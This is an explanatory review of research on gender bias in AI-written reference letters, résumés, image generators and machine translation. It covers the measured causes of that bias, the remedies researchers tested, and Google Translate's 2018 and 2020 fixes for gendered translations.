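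In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger set of documents, all German résumés. They combined each of 30 real job-matching profiles, which contained no personal details, with 40 names, half of them male. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several versions of Qwen 3, an open Chinese model, each wrote 1,200 résumés. Every name received every profile, so the supplied qualifications were identical for male and female names. Leininger and colleagues counted agentic and communal words from established German lists and found no consistent gender difference across the models.

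A résumé mainly lists skills, jobs and qualifications, so it offers fewer chances than a reference letter to call someone warm or a natural leader. These résumés included a short profile and a snippet of a cover letter, but the applicant writes those, while a reference letter gives another person's judgement. The result makes it less likely that every current model uses more agentic language for men in every professional document, but it doesn't show how the same models would write a reference letter.

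### Telling the model to avoid bias

The simplest remedy is to ask for an unbiased letter. Wan and Chang tested this on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their 2,400 requests for letters gave a person's name, gender, race, age and occupation, but no achievements. They ran each request once unchanged and once with an added sentence telling the model to display no biases in language agency across gender or race.

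To score the results, they trained a new classifier on sentences that ChatGPT had rewritten in both an agentic and a communal version. Pairing the versions reduced the risk that the classifier would learn to associate "she" with communal language. It labelled 92% of test sentences correctly. For each letter, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. They averaged these differences for each group of people and used the variance between the groups' averages as the score, where zero means equal treatment.

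| Variance in reference letters | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.56 | 3.15 | 8.02 | 51.36 |
| Llama 3 | 44.93 | 23.65 | 26.29 | 20.30 |
| Mistral | 59.06 | 69.88 | 7.90 | 47.24 |

The instruction greatly reduced the gender gap in ChatGPT's letters. The original variance of 43.56 corresponds to a gap of roughly 9 or 13 percentage points between men and women, depending on which version of the variance formula Wan and Chang used. With the instruction, the gap was about 3 points. But the differences between racial groups in ChatGPT's letters became much larger. In Mistral, the instruction increased both gender and racial bias, and only Llama 3 improved on both.

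Variance doesn't show which group was favoured, and the instruction sometimes reversed the bias instead of removing it. In ChatGPT's reviews of white professors, a gap of 5.6 points in men's favour became a gap of 16.8 points in women's favour. In other cases, the gap grew. Mistral's letters for Black men and women differed by 4.4 points before the instruction and 13 points after it.

These results cover one wording of the instruction and three old models. Newer models follow instructions better, but they might still overcorrect. The instruction is meant to make the descriptions equal, and it leaves the name and pronouns in the letter, so the person's gender is still obvious.

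Wan and Chang's comparison doesn't establish their other conclusion, that language models write more biased letters than people do. They had no human letters, so they used the ChatGPT and Alpaca letters from the 2023 biography experiment as a substitute. They found a smaller gender gap in letters written from a detailed biography than in letters written from a name and a job. The people and occupations differed too, so the biography may not be the reason. Still, giving the model a full record is a sensible precaution, and it leaves less for the model to invent.

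### Rewriting selected sentences

In the conference version of their paper, Wan and Chang (2025) added a remedy that doesn't depend on the model's ability to recognize a fair letter. The model writes the letter as usual, a classifier picks out the communal sentences, and the model then revises only those sentences. Wan and Chang report that this "selective rewrite" was more effective and more reliable than the instruction.

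A general instruction leaves the model to decide what bias means and can change the whole letter, while selective rewriting changes specific sentences and keeps the rest. Selective rewriting also applies the same rule to everyone. If Emily's letter has five communal sentences and Daniel's has two, the procedure revises five sentences in hers and two in his.

However, a method that uses a classifier to choose its edits will tend to do well when a similar classifier measures the outcome. Human readers or a different measure would be a more independent check.

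The procedure also treats communal language as a fault. A sentence about how well a nurse comforts frightened patients may be true and relevant to the job, and removing it makes the letter less accurate. Turning it into a claim about leadership could be worse if nothing in the nurse's record supports that claim. A careful version of the procedure would compare each sentence with the record before changing it.

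A selective rewrite, like an instruction, leaves the name and pronouns in place. Even without them, letters with equal amounts of agentic language could still reveal the person's gender through other word choices.

Mao and colleagues recommend a less automated version, in which referees check a chatbot's draft for too much interpersonal praise, possibly with help from LIWC or a second pass by a language model. This relies on people noticing the problem. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examines whether a model's bias carries over into the work of students who write with its help.

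### Removing the clues to gender

A stricter remedy is to hide the person's gender from the letter's readers. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tested how far gender can be hidden in 8,992 human-written letters for applicants to an anaesthesiology training programme in the United States. About 69% of the letters were for men.

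They first removed the names and trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to guess each applicant's gender. With the pronouns still in place, the model was right 99.9% of the time. They then replaced explicitly male words with their female counterparts, so that "he" became "she" and "fraternity" became "sorority", and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell to 63%.

A model that answered "male" every time would score 69%, which is higher than the 63% that DistilBERT scored and that Alexander and colleagues call well above chance. A better measure is the average of the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men, because any form of guessing then scores about 50%. DistilBERT identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, for an average of 57%, so the wording revealed only a little about gender.

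Alexander and colleagues next used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's prediction, to find the words that revealed gender. The models associated words such as "delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian" with women, and "respectful", "humble" and "military" with men. The researchers blanked out the ten most predictive nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, then retrained the models.

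| Average of the accuracy for women and for men | Openly gendered words replaced | Telltale words also removed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 57% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | 55% | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 56% | 50% |

For DistilBERT, the change is too small to distinguish from chance with about 900 test letters. RoBERTa, a larger model of the same type, did slightly better after the removal. Llama 2's apparent success probably came from no longer distinguishing between letters at all, since its overall accuracy rose to 69%, the score for answering "male" every time. The other two models' results show that some information about gender was still there.

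Removing these words also damages the letters. The blanks leave sentences incomplete, and Alexander and colleagues accept that the result suits software better than human readers. Some words that hint at gender also give facts about the applicant. Deleting "military" and "combat" from a veteran's letter hides relevant experience, whether the veteran is a man or a woman.

Gender was much easier to recover from the German résumés, even though they showed no broad agentic or communal difference. Leininger and colleagues removed the names and contact details and merged masculine and feminine job titles, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and tested it on résumés from profiles it hadn't seen. Half the résumés originally had male names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 82.5% of the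 time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini and 67% for the 8B version of Qwen 3.

Most of this came from a few words that carry no stereotype. All three models used *Fachkraft* more often in résumés with female names, although it is a neutral word for a skilled worker or specialist that people recommend as inclusive. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann*, which literally means "specialist man", and Gemini used *Profi*. Leininger and colleagues had merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form *Fachfrau*, but the models would seldom use *Fachfrau* if they were already using *Fachkraft* for women.

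The résumés and the American letters differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. A plausible reason the models' gender clues were stronger is that one model writing 1,200 résumés can repeat the same small habit in most of them, while the differing habits of thousands of referees partly cancel out. Software that screens applications could learn such a habit from past decisions, even if no human reader would notice it. The experiment doesn't show that any employer's software does this.

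Merging *Fachkraft* with *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* would remove the strongest clue, but the classifier might then use others. Leininger and colleagues also suggest a simpler precaution, leaving names and other signs of gender out of the request. A referee could do the same by asking for a letter about "the candidate" and adding the name and pronouns afterwards. The model would then have no sign of the candidate's gender unless the record contained one, such as a mention of a women's football team. None of these experiments tested this approach on reference letters.

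## Evidence on where the defaults come from

A gendered default can enter a system at several points. The training text or images may be skewed, and an image model's text encoder may carry that skew into its encoding of the prompt. A system that favours the most likely output can produce the same gender almost every time, even when the underlying skew is moderate. Some translation systems translate through English, which can remove information about a person's gender. Post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, can then change the default.

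These causes can all operate at once, and the evidence for them varies in strength. Some studies show a cause by changing one part of a system and observing a change in the output. Others find only a correlation. Most evidence about training data is of this weaker kind, because a proper experiment would require retraining the model on changed data.

### Training images

Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a family of public collections of web images and their captions. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label nearly 200 million people in one of these collections. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women, and the rest had no clear gender label. Men made up about 55% of the people with a clear label. This imbalance is far too small to explain by itself why image generators draw almost all mechanics as men.

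The connection is clearer for individual words. For more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "client", the researchers found the training images with that word in the caption and calculated women's share. They then generated 100 pictures for each word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. Women's share of the training images had a correlation of 0.80 with their share of the generated pictures, so it accounts for about 64% of the variation between words.

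This is a correlation, and Stable Diffusion was trained on images from a larger LAION collection that the researchers expected to be similar. But the generated pictures can't have influenced the older web images, so the data are a likely cause. As with the Basque job titles, the shares can differ even when the correlation is high.

### The bias amplification paradox

A model learns to fit its training data, so it is puzzling that its output should be more skewed than the data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated this for 62 jobs. They used four prompts per job, generated 500 pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and compared them with 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job. For each job, they calculated:

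amplification = |women's % of generated pictures − 50| − |women's % of training images − 50|

Amplification here is measured against the training data, while the amplification gap used in audits compares output with the workforce. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated pictures. Their share therefore went from 25 to 40 points below 50%, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average across jobs and prompts was 12.57 points.

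But the test prompts never stated a gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. Captions often mention gender when it is unusual for the job. They stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated a gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't, and they were also 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and then used the captions themselves as prompts:

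| What they compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Test prompts with any captions mentioning the job | 12.57 points |
| Test prompts with captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Test prompts with the most similarly worded captions | 6.76 points |
| Test prompts with similar captions that don't state a gender | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |
| Training captions that don't state a gender, used as prompts | 2.05 points |

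Matching the captions to the prompts removes about 65% of the apparent amplification and leaves 4.35 points. The remainder depends on the prompt's wording. It is 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" a worker.

The 0.68 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many captions stated a gender and the model followed it 98% of the time. The generated shares were therefore almost bound to match the training shares. The 2.05 figure, which comes from captions without a stated gender, is a better test, although those captions can still contain clues, such as a beard.

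The first four rows differ only in the standard of comparison, so they correct the measurement but don't show what caused the skew. In the last two, changing the prompt changed the output, which is causal evidence about wording, but none of the rows involved a change to the training data.

The study changes the explanation for the male skew in pictures generated from "a photo of an engineer", though the skew itself is just as large. If captions say "female mechanic" for a woman and just "mechanic" for a man, a model can learn that the plain word means a man. Balancing the images might not be enough to correct this. Suppose a training set had 100 male and 100 female mechanics, captioned with the same habits. The plain captions would describe 70 men and 32 women, so women would be only 31% of the mechanics with plain captions.

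Audits that compare generated pictures with employment figures can't show whether a model amplified bias in its training data, because a gap may already have existed in the training images. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, make this point about earlier research on Stable Diffusion.

### The text encoder

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate the encoder's effect from that of the LAION images.

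The numbers CLIP uses to represent a prompt can lean towards one gender even when the prompt is gender-neutral. *Bias Begets Bias*, a 2024 paper, compares job titles with their male and female versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity between "firefighter" and "male firefighter" was 0.971, compared with 0.919 for "female firefighter". "Chemist", "chef" and "architect" were also closer to their male versions, by 0.03 to 0.04.

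*FAIRT2V* (2026) connects this lean to the output of text-to-video models. The researchers measured CLIP's lean for 16 jobs. For four jobs, they also report the gender shares in 100 videos per job generated from a gender-neutral prompt, which closely followed the lean. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the text encoder. A correlation across so few jobs doesn't establish this, since the video generator could have learned the same stereotypes from its own training data.

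*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) adds a "male" or "female" component to CLIP's embedding of a prompt and feeds the result to FLUX.1-dev. According to the paper, this is enough to steer the picture, although the model also has a second text encoder. An intervention like this can show that the encoder's output affects gender, but not that the default originates there. Similarly, adding the word "female" to a prompt changes the picture, but that doesn't show that the default came from the prompt's original wording.

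The encoder may mostly pass on a skew from its own training data. Girrbach and colleagues also examined versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. In one version, the gender balance of the training images accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in how strongly the model associated words with women or men, depending on the test photographs.

### Masculine forms in translation data

Researchers can rarely inspect all the data a translation system was trained on. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) chose older speech-translation models because they were trained only on a public collection of talks. The models translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. In Italian, "I have become a student" uses *diventata* if the speaker is a woman and *diventato* if the speaker is a man, and the voice may be the only clue to the speaker's gender.

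For the words that referred to speakers in this way, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of uses in the training data on average, depending on the language. The researchers then replaced the model's representation of the audio with zeros, so that it could use only the translation so far. In their main model, the average probability of the masculine form was then 74% to 81%, above its share of the training data. In a second type of model, it was 63% to 64%, slightly below that share, which shows that models do not always exaggerate the imbalance in their data.

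The data counts are rough because they include every use of a word. *Diventato* also agrees with masculine nouns for things, so many of its uses may not describe men.

Conti and colleagues conclude that the models don't simply copy the more common gender of each word in the training data. When the main model produced a feminine form, the masculine form was more common in that data 86% to 92% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the data has no effect, because a model that translates women's speech correctly has to use feminine forms even when they are less common.

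Their next test, which is causal, is more informative. They hid the parts of the audio that most affected the choice of gender, which changed 52% to 67% of the main model's feminine forms to masculine but only 19% to 25% of its masculine forms to feminine. This suggests that the model depends on evidence from the voice to produce a feminine form but often produces a masculine one without it.

### Favouring the likeliest output

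Many translation systems use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step and returns the best-scoring one. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling in German-to-English translation. When the human translation contained "she", sampling reproduced it 35% of the time and beam search did so 4% of the time. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%.

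The cause is less certain than these figures suggest. Beam search normally gives better translations, so the researchers trained the beam-search model much less to make the two systems equal in overall quality. The difference could come from the search, the shorter training or both.

A second test avoids this problem by changing only how fully trained models choose their words. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose the most likely word more often, raised the share of masculine pronouns in English translations. In German translations, it instead raised the share of the pronoun *sie*, which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is therefore more common than *er* (he). Lower temperatures therefore favour the more frequent word, whatever its gender.

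A translation model may be able to produce the correct gendered form even when beam search doesn't return it. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, made the search produce candidate translations with different genders, then used clues in the source sentence to choose between them. This strongly improved accuracy on WinoMT for three language pairs without retraining.

Image generators don't search for a single most likely picture, but a setting called the guidance scale has a similar effect. At each step, the model predicts how to refine the picture with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference. The scale controls by how much. In a simplified form:

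odds of a man = odds without the prompt × (how many times better a man fits the prompt)<sup>scale</sup>

Suppose a model generates men and women equally often without a prompt, and has learned that men fit "engineer" four times better. At a guidance scale of 1, the odds are 4 to 1, so 80% of the engineers are men. At 2, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, and at 3 they are 64 to 1, or 98%. Real generators don't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows how a stronger response to the prompt can also strengthen a stereotype.

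In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) split the total bias into *model bias*, the distance from the target at a reference guidance scale, and *guidance bias*, the change when a user moves to another scale. In FLUX.2, the bias grew as they raised the scale. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 corrected at one scale also drifted from its target at others.

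Roos and colleagues varied other settings too, including how much fresh noise the system adds while it refines a picture. They tested Stable Diffusion and small models trained on deliberately skewed data. Changing the settings could increase or reduce the bias of the same trained model. Both studies provide causal evidence, which means that an audit of an image model measures the settings as well as the model.

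### Translation by way of English

A system with few examples of a language pair may translate through a third language. If an Italian woman says she felt *alienata*, the English "I felt alienated" doesn't show her gender, and the system then has to choose between *aliéné* and *aliénée* in French.

In *Gender Lost In Translation*, Cabrera and Niehues (2023) tested this by translating between Italian and French with English, German or Spanish as the bridge language. The table shows their results for words that refer to the speaker. The gender gap is 1 minus the ratio of the lower accuracy to the higher, so zero means equal accuracy.

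| Bridge language | Feminine words correct | Masculine words correct | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2% | 48.7% | 0.61 |
| German | 18.4% | 49.8% | 0.63 |
| Spanish | 29.4% | 45.7% | 0.36 |

The percentages are low partly because synonyms of the expected word count as wrong. With Spanish as the bridge language, accuracy rose for feminine words and fell slightly for masculine ones, so better overall translation can't explain the smaller gap.

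The gap depends on whether the bridge language marks gender in the particular words that the translation needs, so more gender marking overall doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. German marks gender much more than English but was no better as a bridge, probably because German adjectives don't change with gender in sentences like "I was tired".

Each bridge language needed a model with different training data, so the experiment changed more than the bridge. Comparing direct and bridged translation within one model is cleaner. In the model trained on English pairs, translating directly between Italian and French reduced the gap only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.58. In the other two models, direct translation was worse than using the bridge, with a gap of 0.70 instead of 0.63 for German and 0.53 instead of 0.36 for Spanish. Cabrera and Niehues conclude that, for words about the speaker, using a bridge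 becomes fairer than direct translation when the bridge language marks gender more.

These were small research models, and the results don't show how much current services depend on English as a bridge between other languages. Bridging also can't explain why a system uses "he" for a doctor when it translates from Turkish into English, because that translation doesn't need a bridge.

### What post-training changes

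Manna and colleagues tested three related models, so their results can show at which stage of training a default appears or changes. Llama 2 is a general language model. TowerBase is Llama 2 further trained on multilingual text, including translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks.

Their measure of the default, *Prior Bias*, uses WinoMT sentences in which "they" has replaced "he" or "she". An example is "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." With no clue to the developer's gender, neither Italian form is wrong. The masculine Prior Bias is:

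masculine translations / (masculine + feminine translations) × 100%

Prior Bias measures which gender a model chooses when the sentence gives no clue, excluding translations with no detectable gender. The researchers compare it with a pair score, the share of "he" and "she" sentence pairs in which the model gets both versions right, to see whether the model responds to a clue. A model could use masculine forms for 85% of the "they" sentences and still translate every "she" correctly.

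| Model | Masculine Prior Bias | Both sentences in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 36.7% |

The masculine default was already strong in Llama 2, so it came from the first large training run. More training on translations left it unchanged, and instruction tuning reduced it by about 10 percentage points. Instruction tuning raised accuracy for women from 22.6% to 52.0% and lowered accuracy for men from 78.4% to 72.9%, so part of the improvement is a general shift towards feminine forms. But the pair score also tripled, so the model was responding to the pronoun more often.

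The comparison before and after tuning is causal evidence that the tuning stage as a whole affects the defaults, at least in this one family of fairly old models. It doesn't show which part of the tuning mattered, and the prompt format also changed slightly between the two tests.

Manna and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier words as it produces the next one. In one part of the model, the weight on "she" or "her" rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came before the default changed. They suggest that instruction tuning taught the model to use a signal it had already learned to detect, but acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

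The change in the default is larger in stories. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about a character with a given job. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 jobs. Software classified the character's gender from the name and matched human labels in 98.8% of a sample of 3,000.

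Women were the main characters in most stories, typically 65% to just over 80%. Their average share was 14 to 29 percentage points above their share of the US workforce, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, while men did so in only five.

The order of the jobs remained stereotypical. Chen and colleagues ranked them by the share of men in the stories, then compared this ranking with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seemed. They used Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of jobs in the same order. The average across the ten models was 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the employment figures, so the stories agreed with the ratings on about 82% of pairs and with the employment figures on about 78%. The difference is modest, but all ten models matched the ratings more closely than the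 employment figures.

A model can write more women characters in every job and still rank the jobs in the same order by their share of women. Suppose a model's characters are women in 90% of stories about nurses, 70% about teachers and 10% about engineers. If later training multiplies the odds of a woman by nine for every job, the shares become 99%, 95% and 50%. Engineers are now evenly split, but the order of the jobs is the same, and almost no nurses are men.

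Chen and colleagues think that post-training probably caused the increase in women, perhaps because developers were trying to correct an older imbalance. Their evidence is that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without this kind of post-training, used male characters in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and was trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. A model that often reuses a few names could also produce too many women without any deliberate correction.

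A fairer test would compare the same model before and after post-training, as Manna and colleagues did for translation. Meta and Google have released both versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, two of the model families used to generate the stories.

Even if post-training caused the increase, it doesn't seem to have created a general preference for women. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote mostly about women in these stories, but in the *ProText* rewrites they favoured "he" for jobs without a clear stereotype.

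## Google Translate's 2018 fix and its 2020 replacement

Google's first fix for Google Translate kept the gendered default and added a second translation beside it. Kuczmarski announced on 6 December 2018 that the website would show both feminine and masculine translations for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. Google left its phone apps and non-binary gender for later.

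The technology news site VentureBeat described three options in its report on a 2020 talk by Barak Turovsky, a director of product at Google. The system could choose a translation more or less at random, learn from users' reactions to translations, or show several translations and let the user pick. Google chose the last, so someone who types "nurse" gets both *enfermera* and *enfermero* in Spanish. This avoids guessing, but it only helps if someone is looking at the screen and knows which form is right.

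### Three steps for a Turkish sentence

For single words, Google added gender labels to the dictionary behind the service. Sentences needed a new system, which *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes in three steps.

Google's system first used a classifier to detect whether a Turkish query left someone's gender open. Turkish often omits the pronoun, so a list of pronouns wouldn't have been enough. "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?", and neither Turkish word is a pronoun. Google had people judge thousands of Turkish examples and trained a neural network on their answers. The network had to be fast because it added a step before the translation.

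The second step produced the feminine and masculine translations. Google divided its training sentences into those with feminine words, those with masculine words and those with neither. It then trained the translation model to recognise a gender tag at the start of the source sentence. For a query the classifier had marked as neutral, the system requested three translations, one with a feminine tag, one with a masculine tag and one with no tag, which gave the usual default. With a tag, the model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

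The third step checked that the feminine and masculine versions each had the correct gender and were otherwise identical. In one of Johnson's examples, the pronouns were right but one version used "really" where the other used "actually", so the system rejected the pair and showed only the default.

### What happened to 1,000 Turkish queries

Johnson estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous and so eligible for two translations. He put the system's *recall*, the share of eligible queries that received both, at about 60%. Out of every 1,000 Turkish queries, then, about 60 showed both translations and about 40 eligible ones still showed a single default.

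The check probably caused most of this loss. The gender tags failed only about 1% of the time, so they can account for only one or two of the 40 missing pairs. Google hasn't published how many neutral queries the classifier missed, but Johnson attributes the low recall to the cautious final step.

The check rejected so many pairs because the model wrote the two versions separately and had learned to write each from different sentences. As an invented example, suppose a sentence involves ten choices of wording, and the two versions agree on each choice 95% of the time. If the choices are independent, all ten will match in about 60% of cases (0.95<sup>10</sup>). With 20 choices, only 36% of pairs would pass. Small differences add up, so longer sentences are more likely to fail the check.

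A looser check would have let Google Translate show more pairs, but the second translation could then have added a new stereotype. A model that learned its feminine versions from sentences about women could translate the same word as "assertive" for a man and "bossy" for a woman. Requiring otherwise identical wording prevents this.

### The rewriter

In April 2020, Google extended the three-step system to translations from English into Spanish, its most popular language pair, and replaced the system for Turkish. In *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, Johnson (2020) attributes the replacement to the old system's low recall and the amount of data needed to build a classifier for every source language.

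The replacement translates the sentence once, as usual. If the English contains a gender that the source doesn't specify, a *rewriter* changes the translation to the other gender, so "he is a doctor" becomes "she is a doctor". A final check still confirms that nothing but gender has changed. The pair is much more likely to pass because the rewriter starts from the first translation, so it is unlikely to replace "really" with "actually".

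To train the rewriter, Google needed millions of pairs of English sentences that differed only in gender. No such collection was available, so it made one from ordinary English text by having a program swap the pronouns. "He" and "she" are easy to swap, but "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his":

| Original | Candidates | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| She lost her keys | He lost him keys; He lost his keys | He lost his keys |
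| I met her yesterday | I met him yesterday; I met his yesterday | I met him yesterday |

In the other direction, "his" can become "her" or "hers". The program generated all the candidates, and a language model trained on millions of English sentences picked the best one. "Lost his keys" is common in English and "lost him keys" is not, so the choice is usually easy. Software that analyses grammar could also have made the choice, but it would have needed hand-labelled examples in each language, whereas a language model can learn from plain text.

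Google trained the rewriter on the resulting pairs in both directions, masculine to feminine and feminine to masculine, and added versions with different punctuation and capitalization. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time, the same rate as the old tagged model. The gain in recall therefore came from keeping the rest of the sentence the same, not from better control of gender.

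The rewriter also removed the need for a separate classifier, because the system can look for gendered words in the English translation instead. The Finnish pronoun *hän* never specifies gender, so when a translation from Finnish contains "he" or "she", the translation model has probably added the gender. One English rewriter can serve many genderless languages, and Google launched it for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian as well as Turkish.

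This shortcut doesn't work for every sentence. In a Hungarian sentence about someone's mother, the pronoun is neutral, but a second translation with "he" would be wrong. The system tries to identify source sentences that leave the gender open, but Johnson doesn't explain how it does this without a classifier.

Spanish needs a more complex rewriter. To change the gender of "the tired doctor", a system has to turn *el médico cansado* into *la médica cansada*, changing the article, noun and adjective. Swapping pronouns in a large body of text wouldn't produce such training pairs. English sources are also harder to judge than Finnish ones, because an English "she" may explain a feminine form in the translation. These difficulties probably explain why English-to-Spanish translation launched with the older method.

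### How Google measured the improvement

Google introduced a measure called *bias reduction*. It counts a translation as biased if it chooses a gender that the source doesn't specify, and compares the old and new systems:

bias reduction = (old rate of biased translations − new rate) / old rate

If the old system is biased 90% of the time and the new one 45% of the time, the bias reduction is (90 − 45) / 90, or 50%.

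For Turkish, bias reduction rose from 60% with the 2018 system to 95% with the rewriter. For Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, it was at least 90%. Applied to the 100 eligible queries in the earlier example, and assuming that a system with only one translation would have chosen a gender for all of them, the Turkish figures look like this:

| Per 1,000 Turkish queries | Gender left to the user | One gendered default |
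|---|---|---|
| Before December 2018 | 0 | 100 |
| Three-step system, 2018 | 60 | 40 |
| Rewriter, 2020 | 95 | 5 |

A system that offered both "he" and "she" translations for every sentence, even one about someone's mother, would score 100% on bias reduction. Google therefore also reported *precision*, the share of displayed pairs that were right to display, which averaged 97%.

Google measured its own system, and Johnson doesn't say how many sentences it tested or how it chose them. The score also doesn't show which gender the remaining defaults favor. It would be the same whether the last five queries all came back as "he" or were split between "he" and "she".

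The Turkish subtitle test by Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal provides a rough outside comparison. In 2024, Google Translate offered both genders or avoided a pronoun for 72% of their sentences. If the other 28% all received a single gender, the bias reduction on these sentences was at most 72%, even if the old system had chosen a gender every time. That is well below 95%, though film dialogue may be harder than the queries Google tested.

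### Errors the second translation didn't fix

Criticism began within days of the 2018 launch. Eva Vanmassenhove, then a doctoral student at Dublin City University, told the translation-industry news site Slator that the main problem was translation from English, not into it. Google's new feature covered only single words when translating from English. She said that in French and Spanish, "I am a nurse" would still come out feminine and "I am a surgeon" masculine.

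In her other example, Google's Spanish translation defaulted to a masculine form for "I am beautiful" but a feminine one for "I am a beautiful surgeon". Neither "beautiful" nor "surgeon" consistently determined the gender, so correcting a list of stereotyped words would not have solved the problem. The 2020 launch extended paired translations to Spanish sentences, but not to French ones.

In a test for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, Kayser-Bril found errors in 182 of 440 translations of job titles between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Most of the errors turned feminine titles into masculine ones. Google blamed the errors on translating through English, which the paired translations did not change.

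*Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) reports that Google Translate gave masculine Italian forms for 91 of 157 gender-neutral English words and feminine forms for 32, even though the launch covered this language pair. These counts put each word in one category, so they don't show how often the website offered both forms.

Google Translate has a different limitation with sentences about two people. Zahraei and Emami tested it on six genderless languages, three of which (Turkish, Finnish and Persian) have had paired translations into English since 2020. In one Turkish example, Sally and Adam are rivals, and the genderless pronoun "o" is used for the one who runs faster. Google's translation was "He runs faster."

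For sentences like this, in which a stereotype could influence the choice of pronoun, Google used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19% of the time. When the sentence was about leadership, the figures were 84% and 14%. Even for traits associated with women, "he" was almost three times as common as "she". The researchers assigned each output to a single category, so they could again have missed a second translation on the website.

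The same study included sentences in which the context determines the gender. An Indonesian example describes an uncle who is an astronaut and an aunt who is a chef, then adds that *dia* often prepares food in zero gravity. Google chose "she", presumably because the aunt is a chef, although zero gravity points to the uncle. Across these sentences, "he" and "she" should have appeared about equally often, but Google used "he" 85% of the time and was right in only 55% of cases. Showing both forms would not be a good solution here because one of them is wrong, so the system needs to work out from context who the pronoun refers to.

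### Hungarian into Spanish

In August 2020, Farkas and Németh found that Google offered paired translations of Hungarian sentences only into English, not into Spanish or French.

Rózsavári, whose results appeared in 2026, typed short Hungarian sentences into Google Translate and recorded the Spanish. She chose jobs traditionally associated with men or with women, along with 50 everyday activities. Each sentence came back with one gender. Counting her published lists gives these totals:

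| Hungarian sentences | *Él* (he) | *Ella* (she) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 jobs associated with men | 49 | 1 |
| 24 jobs associated with women | 2 | 22 |
| 50 activities | 34 | 16 |

In the first group, Google gave only the fashion designer a feminine translation. It made the engineers, lawyers, ministers and mayors masculine, although Spanish has well-established feminine forms for these jobs. In the second group, five of the Hungarian titles end in *-nő* (woman), so a feminine translation is correct. Google made 17 of the other 19 feminine, including the beautician, the flight attendant and the yoga teacher. The exceptions were a cashier and an event organiser.

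The totals show a sharp division along stereotyped lines, which the generic masculine can't explain. Rózsavári picked the jobs herself, so her totals aren't an estimate of how often Google uses masculine forms for jobs in general.

The genders assigned to activities are even harder to explain by grammar. Spanish verbs don't show the subject's gender, and speakers usually leave the pronoun out, so *barre* alone can mean "he sweeps" or "she sweeps". Google Translate added a pronoun and wrote *él barre*. It also used *él* for programming, driving and negotiating, and *ella* for sewing, cooking, dancing and putting on make-up. It used *él* for ordinary shopping but *ella* for browsing round the shops.

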